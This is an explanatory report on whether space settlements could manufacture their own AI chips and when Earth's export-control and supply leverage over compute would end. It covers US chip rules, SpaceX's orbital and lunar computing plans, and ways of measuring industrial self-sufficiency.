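# Could a space settlement make its own AI chips, and when would Earth lose control of the supply?

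## What is Earth's leverage over AI compute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, and a handful of companies on Earth make nearly all of the best ones. Governments have used this concentration to influence what others can do with AI, chiefly through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain buyers or places. A space settlement here means a lasting installation on the Moon, on Mars or in orbit, staffed by people, robots or both. It would at first depend on the same companies for its chips. If it could one day make its own, governments on Earth could no longer restrain it by withholding them.

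An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplication and addition. An AI chip does many thousands of these operations at once, and it sits next to fast memory that supplies the weights as quickly as the chip can use them. "Compute" usually means the chips, memory, networking and power together, or the amount of calculation they deliver. Frontier compute is enough to train or run models as capable as the best available at the time, so the amount required changes over time.

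### How large frontier compute is

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026. Amazon runs the site for the AI company Anthropic, and it has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

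Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Epoch AI also counts capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single H100 chip, designed by the American company Nvidia. Colossus 2 leads on this measure, with about 1.1 million units from July 2026, according to an Epoch AI projection. The record was 100,000 units in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months since summer 2024. Planned sites imply somewhat slower growth, with the largest reaching 3.7 million units in January 2028.

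AI chips worldwide amounted to more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January and drew over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that this stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* looks at the chips sold each quarter and finds growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The second figure is lower partly because it leaves out the surge of 2023.

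Training runs have grown faster still. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. The largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so larger runs have very probably followed. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic usually used for training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s, the record in September 2024, would need about 145 days to repeat the Grok 4 run, and Colossus 2 would need about 13.

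### Why governments can control chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms or trained weights. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and a government cannot undo its publication. Trained weights are a file that a thief could carry away on a few drives. A chip is in one place at a time, its owner cannot duplicate it, and it draws power and gives off heat whenever it runs.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms: it is detectable, it is quantifiable, suppliers can exclude particular users from it, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. Regulators could therefore see who was building large systems, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding compute. The paper also warns that these powers could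 be abused, and that better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips.

Later evidence supports the claim about detection, at least for the largest sites. Epoch AI finds data centres using satellite images and building permits, and can often infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch researchers Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

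Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 100 megawatts now supports about 115,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest data centre in the world held in September 2024. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Since 2024, companies barred from buying chips have also learned to rent them in other countries, which weakens any control that covers only shipments. Over the same period, the US government tried to control model weights and gave up. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, created an export category for them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and in November 2026 it removed the category from the regulations.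 The main controls are again on hardware and the software and know-how for making it.

### What US law now restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, has administered the present controls since they began in October 2022. Under its foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Since 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even when the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance in May 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz.

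BIS has also loosened some controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that certain exports to China would be refused and introduced case-by-case review. Chips such as Nvidia's H200 qualify if the exporter meets security conditions. One of the limits is a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and an H200 scores about 15,800.

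On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public can comment. Its main purpose was "to address remote access" to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore still use one remotely in a third country.

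Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, describes the new requirements. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, which is less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Data centres that share their workloads count as one. An owner who bought chips for a permitted purpose may also need a licence before transferring them to a data centre that serves such customers.

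Where the customer is headquartered matters here, regardless of where the data centre is. That would help a regulator deal with a data centre that is not in any country.

The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds five more destinations: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a US parent are exempt, subject to reporting. The official reason, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these five will be sent on elsewhere. The rule also narrows the ways that factories making and packaging chips can show that an outside designer's product falls below the controlled level.

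All this took effect on 19 November 2026, with 30 days' grace for certain shipments already on their way. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving the listed companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

### The three conditions

Supply leverage is the power to limit what others do by withholding goods they cannot replace quickly. It exists only while the good is essential to what the buyer wants to do, its makers are few enough to withhold it together, and replacing it takes a long time.

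AI chips currently meet all three. Compute is essential at the frontier because developers there have kept multiplying how much they use. The makers are also few. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for all of the world total given above, and most of them rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, which buys its most advanced printing machines from a single Dutch firm. Making the chips and making those machines are both chokepoints, steps that so few firms can perform that whoever controls those firms controls the chain.

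China supplies the best evidence on the third condition. It has a large electronics industry, abundant energy and, since 2022, a strong reason to move quickly. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of the country's largest AI data centres, which runs on Huawei's own chips. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, and Chinese companies also use imported and rented chips. Still, the six years from 2022 to 2028 are a long time for such a large industrial power to be catching up, and a settlement would start with much less industry.

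The second condition refers to "Earth's leverage", but Earth has more than one supplier. If the United States refused to sell chips to a settlement, China might sell it inferior ones in smaller numbers. The American refusal would then delay the settlement and leave it with worse chips, but would not stop it. Any one government's leverage is therefore weaker than that of all suppliers together, and would probably end sooner. The most severe case is a complete cut-off, in which all deliveries from Earth to a settlement end, whatever the cause. A settlement that could withstand a complete cut-off could also withstand any single country's embargo.

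### Stopping deliveries and removing a stock

A cut-off keeps new chips from arriving but does not affect the chips already there. On Earth, BIS works around this through the 90-day provision in the November rule, threatening an operator's next shipment to influence what the operator does with the last one. Such a threat works only if the operator still needs more chips.

If chip deliveries stopped, a settlement would quickly fall behind the rest of the world in computing capacity, though how much that mattered would depend on what it wanted to do with its existing chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's raw AI compute grew 2.6-fold over the latest year measured. If that rate continued, the settlement would keep 38 per cent of its original share of world compute after one year, 15 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three, even if none of its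 chips failed. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips do that work better than their raw speed suggests. At that rate, the settlement's share of agent capacity would fall even faster.

Cutting off the supply of new chips does not at first reduce the computing power a settlement already has. A settlement with 100,000 H100s could still repeat the Grok 4 training run in about five months, whatever anyone on Earth had built in the meantime, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same hardware. A cut-off is therefore a good way to keep a rival from taking the lead, but it does little to stop the rival from reaching a fixed, dangerous level of capability that its existing chips already allow. Governments worry about both outcomes, and preventing them can require action at very different dates. To prevent the second by restricting supply,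 governments would have to act before the chips left Earth.

### Other kinds of power

Legal authority over an operator is separate from supply leverage. A government can order a company on its territory to switch off a data centre, however many chips the company owns and wherever it bought them. It is less certain that such an order would bind anyone in space. The Lowy Institute commentary *The cloud is moving into orbit* (September 2026) describes a case where one country's satellite generates the data, another country's company processes it in orbit, and ground stations in a third relay the result. It is unclear which country's law would govern the processing.

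Control of launches is broader than control of chip sales. A state that can ground rockets can hold back food, machinery and people as well as chips, even if chips are cheap and dozens of firms sell them. For now, the two powers have the same effect on a settlement's compute, since every chip in space arrived by rocket. A settlement could later escape one but not the other. For instance, it might have a launch provider that no government on Earth could stop but still have to buy its processors from Nvidia, or it might make its own processors but still import medicine.

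Earth's leverage would last only while all three conditions held. The first would fail if the settlement already had all the chips it needed. The second would fail if the number of suppliers grew or they would not act together, which depends mostly on events on Earth. The third would fail if the settlement could replace its imports before its old chips wore out or became too outdated to be useful. Making its own chips would not be enough if the settlement still imported the chipmaking machines, or the spare parts and materials they consume, because suppliers on Earth could withhold those instead.

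## What would today's orbital and lunar computing projects still import from Earth?

Several companies and governments want to put large amounts of computing in orbit, and SpaceX also wants to build computing satellites on the Moon. SpaceX began as a rocket maker and runs the Starlink internet satellites. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, along with its data centres. SpaceX's plans are the largest and most detailed, so they are the best guide to which parts an AI industry in space would make for itself and which it would keep buying from Earth.

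### SpaceX's AI satellites

SpaceX calls its planned constellation Starmind and its first satellite model AI1. According to the project's web page, *Starmind*, each AI1 will carry computing hardware that draws 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Solar panels will power the chips, and radiators will shed their heat into space. Lasers will send the results to the Starlink network, which will relay them to the ground. Each satellite will be 70 metres wide when unfolded. SpaceX gives a figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne, so each should weigh about two tonnes.

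Matching Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would take about 7,900 of these satellites. Together they would weigh 13,500 to 17,000 tonnes, depending on whether the 70-kilowatt figure refers to average or peak power. All the world's rockets carried about 2,600 tonnes to orbit in 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing in June. SpaceX is therefore relying on Starship, a reusable rocket that it is designing to lift 100 tonnes at a time. Launching the satellites would take 135 to 170 Starship flights.

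SpaceX has published two dates for the first launches. In its prospectus it expects to begin "as early as 2028" and aims to be selling computing capacity from orbit by the end of the decade. On its website it says that its new Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, Texas, should allow it to produce and deploy thousands of AI satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". The web page is undated and may reflect a newer schedule, but there are two reasons to prefer the later date. A company faces legal liability for what it tells investors in a prospectus, and Musk is "usually off by a few years", according to Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs the satellite company Turion Space (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *‘Pure insanity’*, Fortune).

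The satellites also need radio frequencies, and in the United States that requires approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 (FCC, 2026), and on 25 November the commission approved up to one million satellites in order DA 26-1273. The order, the first US authorisation of its kind (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*), allows orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Regulators set such deadlines to stop companies from holding unused frequencies that others want, so the dates are weak evidence of when SpaceX will launch.

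A million AI1s would supply 120 gigawatts of computing, about twelve times what all the world's AI chips drew in January 2026. SpaceX's long-term goal is to add 100 gigawatts of capacity every year. At that pace, satellites the size of AI1 would use up the FCC's million satellites in little more than a year. Even if SpaceX reached the 100 kilowatts per tonne it hopes for, it would have to launch about a million tonnes a year, nearly 400 times the world total for 2025.

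Starship has yet to show that it can do anything like this. Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* reports that it released 20 Starlink satellites on a test flight last summer. A photograph in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) shows that it was still flying tests on 14 November.

### Chips and Terafab

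SpaceX will build the body of each satellite in Texas and is putting up a solar plant in Bastrop, the trade publication SpaceQ reported in June. In its prospectus, SpaceX foresees no serious shortage of solar panels but is much less confident about chips. Orbital computing at scale would need "significantly more than are currently available to us", and SpaceX has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers. It buys processors one order at a time from companies that depend on a small group of advanced fabs, the factories that make chips. Those companies could raise their prices or serve SpaceX's competitors first.

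One precaution is to design AI1 to accept computing modules from any supplier. This makes it easier to switch chip companies, but all the possible suppliers are on Earth.

The more ambitious plan is Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX announced in March 2026 with Tesla, the car company that Musk also runs. The chipmaker Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce enough computing hardware each year to draw a terawatt of power, about a hundred times what all the world's AI chips drew at the start of 2026. A single plant would design lithography masks (the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern), make processors and memory, and package them together. SpaceX also wants to design chips specifically for space.

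SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a "general framework" for Terafab, according to the SpaceX prospectus, and have yet to negotiate any specific project, with its timetable and budget. Neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay involved. SpaceX warns investors that Terafab may fail and that the company might then be unable to get enough chips elsewhere. Even if the factory succeeds, SpaceX expects to keep buying "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies.

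Terafab would also still have to buy the machines that print and etch chip patterns. SpaceX's description of the factory covers masks, chips and packaging, but not these machines. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced printing machines.

Today a government could hold up a SpaceX project by persuading or ordering Nvidia not to sell it chips. If SpaceX had its own working fab, Terafab, it would control the chips as well as the satellites and rockets, and Nvidia's refusal would matter much less. The government would then have to act against SpaceX itself or the firms that supply Terafab with tools and materials. SpaceX and these suppliers would all still be on Earth.

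### Factories on the Moon

SpaceX is interested in the Moon largely because of the weight of its satellites. A satellite's structure, solar panels and radiators are heavy and fairly simple, and launching them from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch them from Earth, according to Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs the lunar rover company Astrolab. The Moon also has no air to slow a launch.

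Under the plan, Starships would first land machinery on the Moon. Robots would then dig up regolith, the loose rock and dust that covers the surface, and extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from it, according to Gerut. Factories would turn these materials into the satellites' heavy parts, which SpaceQ says are chiefly solar arrays and radiators, and assemble the satellites. A "mass driver", an electromagnetic track, would launch each finished satellite into space without a rocket. SpaceX hopes to build millions of AI satellites this way and eventually to reach a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) of computing.

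The chips would come from Earth. In its prospectus, SpaceX expects to make most of the satellites' mass from lunar material and "ship chips and other lower mass elements from Earth". SpaceQ's report has Earth supplying the chips "initially", which would imply that SpaceX means to make chips on the Moon one day. The word "initially" is not in the prospectus sentence or in Osmonbekov (2026), *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*. In a separate passage about future markets, SpaceX does look forward to factories on the Moon and Mars that reduce dependence on supplies from Earth, but it names only fuel, construction materials and unspecified "other essential resources" as their products.

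SpaceX has not said what share would be imported. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a terawatt of satellites weighs ten million tonnes. If a tenth of that came from Earth, SpaceX would have to land a million tonnes on the Moon every year, as much as it hopes one day to lift into Earth orbit. That would give it a strong reason to keep cutting imports, but it would save the most weight by starting with brackets, cables and housings, because the chips weigh very little.

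The parts made on the Moon would depend on imports too. Matthews expects the factories to be fully robotic, because human labour there would be too expensive and dangerous. The robots would need processors and would wear out, especially in lunar dust, which is sharp and clings to equipment. Unless the factories could also make robots and spare parts, a cut-off in supplies from Earth would eventually stop the production of solar panels and radiators.

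None of this exists yet. As of June, SpaceX had not attempted to refuel a Starship in orbit, a step it considers essential for its lunar flights. It tells investors that its lunar and orbital projects "may not achieve commercial viability" and that it may be impossible to determine their timing. Cheaper energy on Earth or slower growth in demand for AI could remove the reason for orbital computing and much of the market for satellites made on the Moon.

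Some outside observers think the plan could work. Jim Cantrell, who runs the rocket company Phantom Space, called it "pure insanity" but also thinks it feasible, because the Moon has the raw materials. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Scientific American that a lunar satellite factory would probably make economic sense. Cantrell and Matthews are hardly neutral, since both used to work for SpaceX and now run space companies. More importantly for the supply of compute, all three discuss whether mining, building and launching are feasible, and none suggests that the chips could be made on the Moon.

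### Other projects

In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a small satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The company used the chip in orbit to train NanoGPT, a very small language model, and to run Google's Gemma model. SpaceX nevertheless states in its prospectus that nobody has ever operated or attempted to operate "orbital AI compute". That claim is defensible only under the prospectus's own definition, which requires a constellation of satellites acting as a data centre. Starcloud has shown that a leading chip can do useful work in orbit, though a single H100 provides far less computing power than frontier AI uses.

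China has more satellites in orbit. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation, which can analyse data in orbit instead of sending it all to the ground. Together the 12 satellites perform about 5,000 trillion operations a second, roughly as many as a handful of H100s. The two organisations plan to have about 2,800 satellites.

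Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month Starcloud-1 flew. The project would put Google's own AI processors (TPUs) on solar-powered satellites. These would fly in tight formation so that laser links could join them into one large computer. In its design study, Google considered a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre. Google planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027.

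Smith cites a list of nine companies, five of them American, that are planning orbital data centres. SpaceX is the only one with FCC approval so far.

NASA's Moon Base is planned as an outpost for astronauts, but it could also supply power, transport and communications that a lunar industry would need. According to Osmonbekov, NASA plans to explore the south pole with robots to find good sites, then build up these services between 2029 and 2032. It will start making the base habitable only after 2032. On 7 November 2026, NASA selected eight companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment over the next decade. It also awarded $1.3 billion to Blue Origin, Impulse Space and Arrow Science and Technology for separate tasks, such as surveying the surface with drones and working out how to move cargo between the Earth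 and the Moon.

NASA is paying for other basic needs. It chose SpaceX to launch communications test satellites on a Starship in 2028, and several companies will work on generating power on the surface and transmitting it wirelessly. Osmonbekov's list of tasks does not include making electronics.

### Where each part would come from

The table shows where each project's parts would be made. Some entries are inferences because the companies rarely discuss every component. For chip tools, "Earth" means that no plan includes making them elsewhere.

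| | SpaceX's AI1 satellites | SpaceX's lunar satellites | Starcloud, Suncatcher and the Chinese constellation | NASA's Moon Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | Earth (Texas) | Moon | Earth | Earth |
| **Solar cells** | Earth (partly Texas) | Moon | Earth | Earth |
| **Radiators** | Earth | Moon | Earth | Earth |
| **Processors** | Earth (outside suppliers, perhaps Terafab later) | Earth | Earth | Earth |
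| **Memory** | Earth (outside suppliers, perhaps Terafab later) | Earth | Earth | Earth |
| **Chip tools** | Earth | Earth | Earth | Earth |
| **Status in December 2026** | Planned for 2027 or 2028 | Planned, with no firm date | One Starcloud satellite and 12 Chinese ones launched; Google's prototypes planned for early 2027 | Contracts awarded; main build-up planned for 2029 to 2032 |

The Moon appears in only one column, and only for the heavy, simple parts. Transport costs explain much of this. NASA puts the price of reaching orbit on the first version of the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, at about $2,700 a kilogram. Aluminium costs around $3 a kilogram on Earth, so launching it at that price multiplies its cost about 900 times. An H100 card weighs about 1.2 kilograms and has sold for $25,000 or more, so launching it adds 13 per cent at most. SpaceX wants Starship to cut launch costs to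 about $185 a kilogram. At that price the metal would still cost some 60 times as much in orbit as on the ground, while launching the card would add less than 1 per cent. Delivery to the Moon costs more than delivery to orbit for both the metal and the card.

A company seeking only profit would therefore move metalwork and solar cell production off Earth first and chipmaking last, if ever. Cheaper rockets would strengthen the case for importing chips, because they would lower delivery costs further but do little to make a lunar fab easier to build. A settlement would need another reason to make its own chips, such as fear of an embargo or a wish to be free of governments on Earth, and doing so would be very expensive.

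Computing could therefore leave Earth long before its supply chain does. If SpaceX met its targets, most of the world's AI compute might be in orbit within a couple of decades, running on lunar solar panels, while every processor still came from a fab on Earth. The amount of computing in space would then be a poor guide to how independent its owners were. The cargo launched from Earth would be a better guide, and the first shipments of chipmaking machines would be stronger evidence of independence than another million satellites.

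## How is a settlement's self-sufficiency measured?

Engineers who plan factories in space usually measure independence by closure, the share of its own parts and machines that an industry can reproduce without imports. A NASA team studied closure in 1980 while designing a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. Their account in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* begins with a test, which is to take the whole factory apart and ask whether it could have made every piece. If there is even one piece it could not have made, the factory lacks full closure and cannot copy itself without help.

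The factory must also generate enough usable energy and control its own operations. A robotic settlement that made all its own parts but relied on operators on Earth would still be dependent, because losing its radio link could stop it just as losing cargo deliveries could.

Full closure is possible in principle, because industry on Earth already has it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Friedman's argument that US factories prove this, since together they can build more factories. To cover leading AI chips, the argument now has to include factories in several countries.

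The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient industry could be. Making each missing part requires a new machine, which has its own parts, some of which may also be missing. If each part adds an average of half a new part to the list, a list of 1,000 eventually grows to 2,000. At 0.9 new parts each, it grows to 10,000, and at one or more, it grows without limit.

An industry that can make every part may still make them too slowly to meet a settlement's needs. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) considers a settlement of 1,000 people that needs 30,000 tonnes of equipment, about 5 per cent of which wears out each year. If the settlement began with 3,000 tonnes and made 1,000 a year, it would never have more than about 19,900 tonnes, because equipment would then be wearing out as fast as it was made. If it made 3,000 tonnes a year instead, it would reach 30,000 in about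 13 years.

### Why closure by mass misleads

Most studies measure closure by mass, because mass determines launch costs. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) explains that 80 per cent closure by this measure means a fifth of each new factory's mass comes from Earth. Studies from around 1980 estimated that closure of 90 to 96 per cent was achievable for particular products. Engineers call the imported parts "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that a body needs in small amounts but cannot make. Typical examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

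*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists the first machines to send to the Moon. They weigh about 7.7 tonnes in total, including about 390 kilograms of electronics. An industry that could reproduce everything except the electronics would have 95 per cent closure by mass, but it could not complete a working excavator or robot.

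The imported share can be smaller still. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes a factory in space that would take in about 143,000 tonnes of lunar material and 4,900 tonnes of goods from Earth, so imports would be 3.3 per cent of the total. The imports include 21 tonnes of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its useful electrical properties. Dopants are one part in 7,000 of the factory's supplies, but silicon solar cells would not work without them.

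Chips are much cheaper to ship than the equipment for making them. Friedman, again quoted by Freitas and Merkle, points out that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment. Closure could therefore rise from 50 to 95 per cent without changing who could stop the settlement from replacing its computers. Turyshev notes more generally that a factory that is 99 per cent local by mass can depend completely on the imported 1 per cent, such as electronics, seals and catalysts.

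### Three other measures

Turyshev proposes measuring self-sufficiency by product coverage, deliveries per resident-year and demonstrated endurance of an interruption.

Product coverage is the local output of an essential product divided by the amount the settlement needs, capped at 100 per cent. Each product has its own figure, so a surplus of steel does not offset a shortage of sensors. The measure's weakness is that a product counts as local even if a local factory makes it from imported materials on imported machines.

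Deliveries per resident-year include those materials and machines, along with fuel and everything else that arrives from Earth. Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people needs about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year to replace what wears out and to grow by 1 per cent. A robotic settlement has no residents, so it would need another measure, such as tonnes delivered each year per megawatt of computing. Both versions measure mass, so a settlement could have a low figure and still depend on a few kilograms of chips from Earth.

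A calculation for a hypothetical pilot plant shows why one measure is not enough. The settlement needs 100 tonnes a year of one family of products, so importing them for ten years would take 1,000 tonnes of deliveries. Instead, it imports a 122.8-tonne plant, including power and cooling equipment, and the plant takes three years to reach full output. Over the ten years, it also imports 150 tonnes of finished products to cover the start-up period, 85 tonnes of materials for the plant and about 61 tonnes of other support. Total deliveries fall to 419 tonnes.

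Once the plant is running at full output, product coverage is 100 per cent, but the plant still needs 16.1 tonnes of imports a year. A supplier could stop production by withholding them. The plant does make it easier to prepare for a cut-off. A store of 100 tonnes of finished products would last one year, while 100 tonnes of the right materials and spare parts would keep the plant running for about six, provided they did not spoil.

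The savings depend on how soon the plant reaches full output. If that took eight years, deliveries over ten years would total 644 tonnes. Local manufacturing also gives the settlement more to maintain. Making all the replacement and expansion equipment for Turyshev's 1,000 residents would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, and the extra generators and radiators would wear out too.

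### How long stocks would last

The third measure, endurance, comes closest to the question of leverage. Elon Musk has proposed an informal version for a city on Mars: would it die out if ships from Earth stopped coming? (Inverse's *SpaceX Mars city* reports the remark.) Turyshev's version gives a length of time for each essential stock:

T = (S − M) / D

Here T is the import-free endurance, S is the usable stock and M is the minimum the settlement must keep. D is the net deficit, the amount the settlement loses or commits to growth each year minus the amount it produces.

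Suppose a settlement has 12 tonnes of coolant and its computers need at least 2 tonnes in circulation. It loses 3 tonnes a year to leaks, and a local plant makes 1 tonne a year. The coolant will last (12 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 5 years. If the pumps also need imported seals and the stored seals will last two years, the settlement's cooling has an endurance of two years. Increasing coolant production to 3 tonnes a year would remove the coolant limit, but the endurance would still be two years because of the seals.

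Recycling can make a reserve last much longer because it reduces the deficit. Turyshev gives the example of a settlement that uses 4 tonnes of water a day, with a usable reserve of 200 tonnes and no local source. The reserve lasts 6.85 years if the settlement recovers 98 per cent of the water it uses, and 137 years if it recovers 99.9 per cent.

A settlement's calculated endurance is only as accurate as the list of stocks it is based on, so Turyshev wants settlements to demonstrate their endurance. A settlement that goes a year without deliveries has shown only that it can last a year, unless it also replaced worn-out equipment and refilled its reserves in that time. Indispensable help from experts on Earth counts as outside support, as do software checks, calibration standards and hidden stores of consumables. Even a properly run trial could fail to reveal that the settlement can't make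 a part that lasts ten years.

Governments on Earth would find the figure harder to work out. They could add up the cargo sent to a settlement but would have to estimate how much remained in storage.

### Spare parts and repair

Machines fail at random, so a settlement that stored only enough spares for the average number of failures would often run out. Turyshev considers 20 identical units with a mean life of 30 years and asks how many spares would cover five years without resupply. The expected number of failures is 20 × 5 / 30, or about 3.3. If the units fail independently, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, and there is a more than 99 per cent chance that eight spares will be enough.

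If the settlement can repair a failed unit in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, it needs a spare only while the repair is under way. The expected number of failures in any five-week period is about 0.07, so one spare gives the same 99 per cent assurance. Fast repair therefore cuts the number of spares needed from eight to one, even though the units fail just as often.

The calculation leaves out ageing, failed repairs and defects that all the units share. Shared defects matter especially for computers, since a settlement might buy thousands of identical chips from one production batch. The workshop also needs supplies. If it repairs machines by fitting imported circuit boards, the settlement has to stock spare boards instead of spare machines. The boards are lighter and easier to store in quantity, but they will also run out.

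### Industries that need each other's products

To last indefinitely, an industry must make more of each essential product than it consumes in making everything. Economists call this kind of analysis input-output analysis, and Turyshev applies it to settlements. In symbols, the condition is

x − Ax ≥ d

where x lists how much of each product the industry makes in a year. A is a table showing how much of each product the industry uses up in making one unit of every other product, so Ax is its total consumption. What remains must cover d, the amounts the settlement needs for everything else, including replacing old equipment.

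Suppose a settlement makes only robots and chips. Each robot contains 20 chips, and robots staff the chip line, which wears out one robot for every 100 chips it makes. The settlement wants 60 robots and 2,000 chips a year for other work. If R is the number of robots it makes and C the number of chips, it needs

R − 0.01C ≥ 60

C − 20R ≥ 2,000

Making 100 robots and 4,000 chips satisfies both conditions exactly. The new robots use 2,000 of the chips, and the chip line wears out 40 of the robots.

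Now suppose that the chip line wears out robots faster, at six for every 100 chips. Building one robot takes 20 chips, and making those chips wears out 1.2 robots. The settlement therefore has a net loss of 0.2 robots for each one it builds, and a bigger factory would lose them faster. No level of output can meet the two conditions.

If the settlement has no chip line, C is zero. It cannot build any robots entirely from its own production, however good its robot factory is and however much metal and power it has. With 10,000 imported chips in store, it could build 500 robots before having to stop.

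Economists can check whether such an industry can sustain itself by calculating a single number from the table, its spectral radius, which must be below 1. It is about 0.45 in the first example and about 1.1 with the harsher chip line. But if an analyst leaves the chip line's entries blank because no such line exists, the spectral radius is zero and the industry appears to pass easily. Turyshev warns that passing this test is no evidence that the necessary processes exist, and adds separate limits on energy and on how much of each product the settlement can make, including a limit of zero chips for a settlement without a chip line.

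### Four levels of independence in computing

A settlement could produce all its own food, metal and power and still import all its computers. Self-sufficiency in computing alone can be divided into four levels.

| Level | What the settlement can do | What it still imports | What happens after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Running imported chips** | Power, cool and operate computers | Complete computers and spare parts | Computing capacity falls as machines fail |
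| **2. Repairing equipment** | Replace faulty parts and make simple ones, such as cables, pumps and circuit boards | All chips | Capacity falls more slowly, and growth stops when spare chips run out |
| **3. Making chips of any kind** | Make simple chips for robots and machinery | Frontier AI chips and memory, and often chipmaking tools and materials | Robots can still get new chips while the chip line lasts, but frontier compute declines |
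| **4. Making frontier chips and their tools** | Make leading processors and memory, and the machines and materials behind them | Nothing essential for computing | Frontier compute can keep growing |

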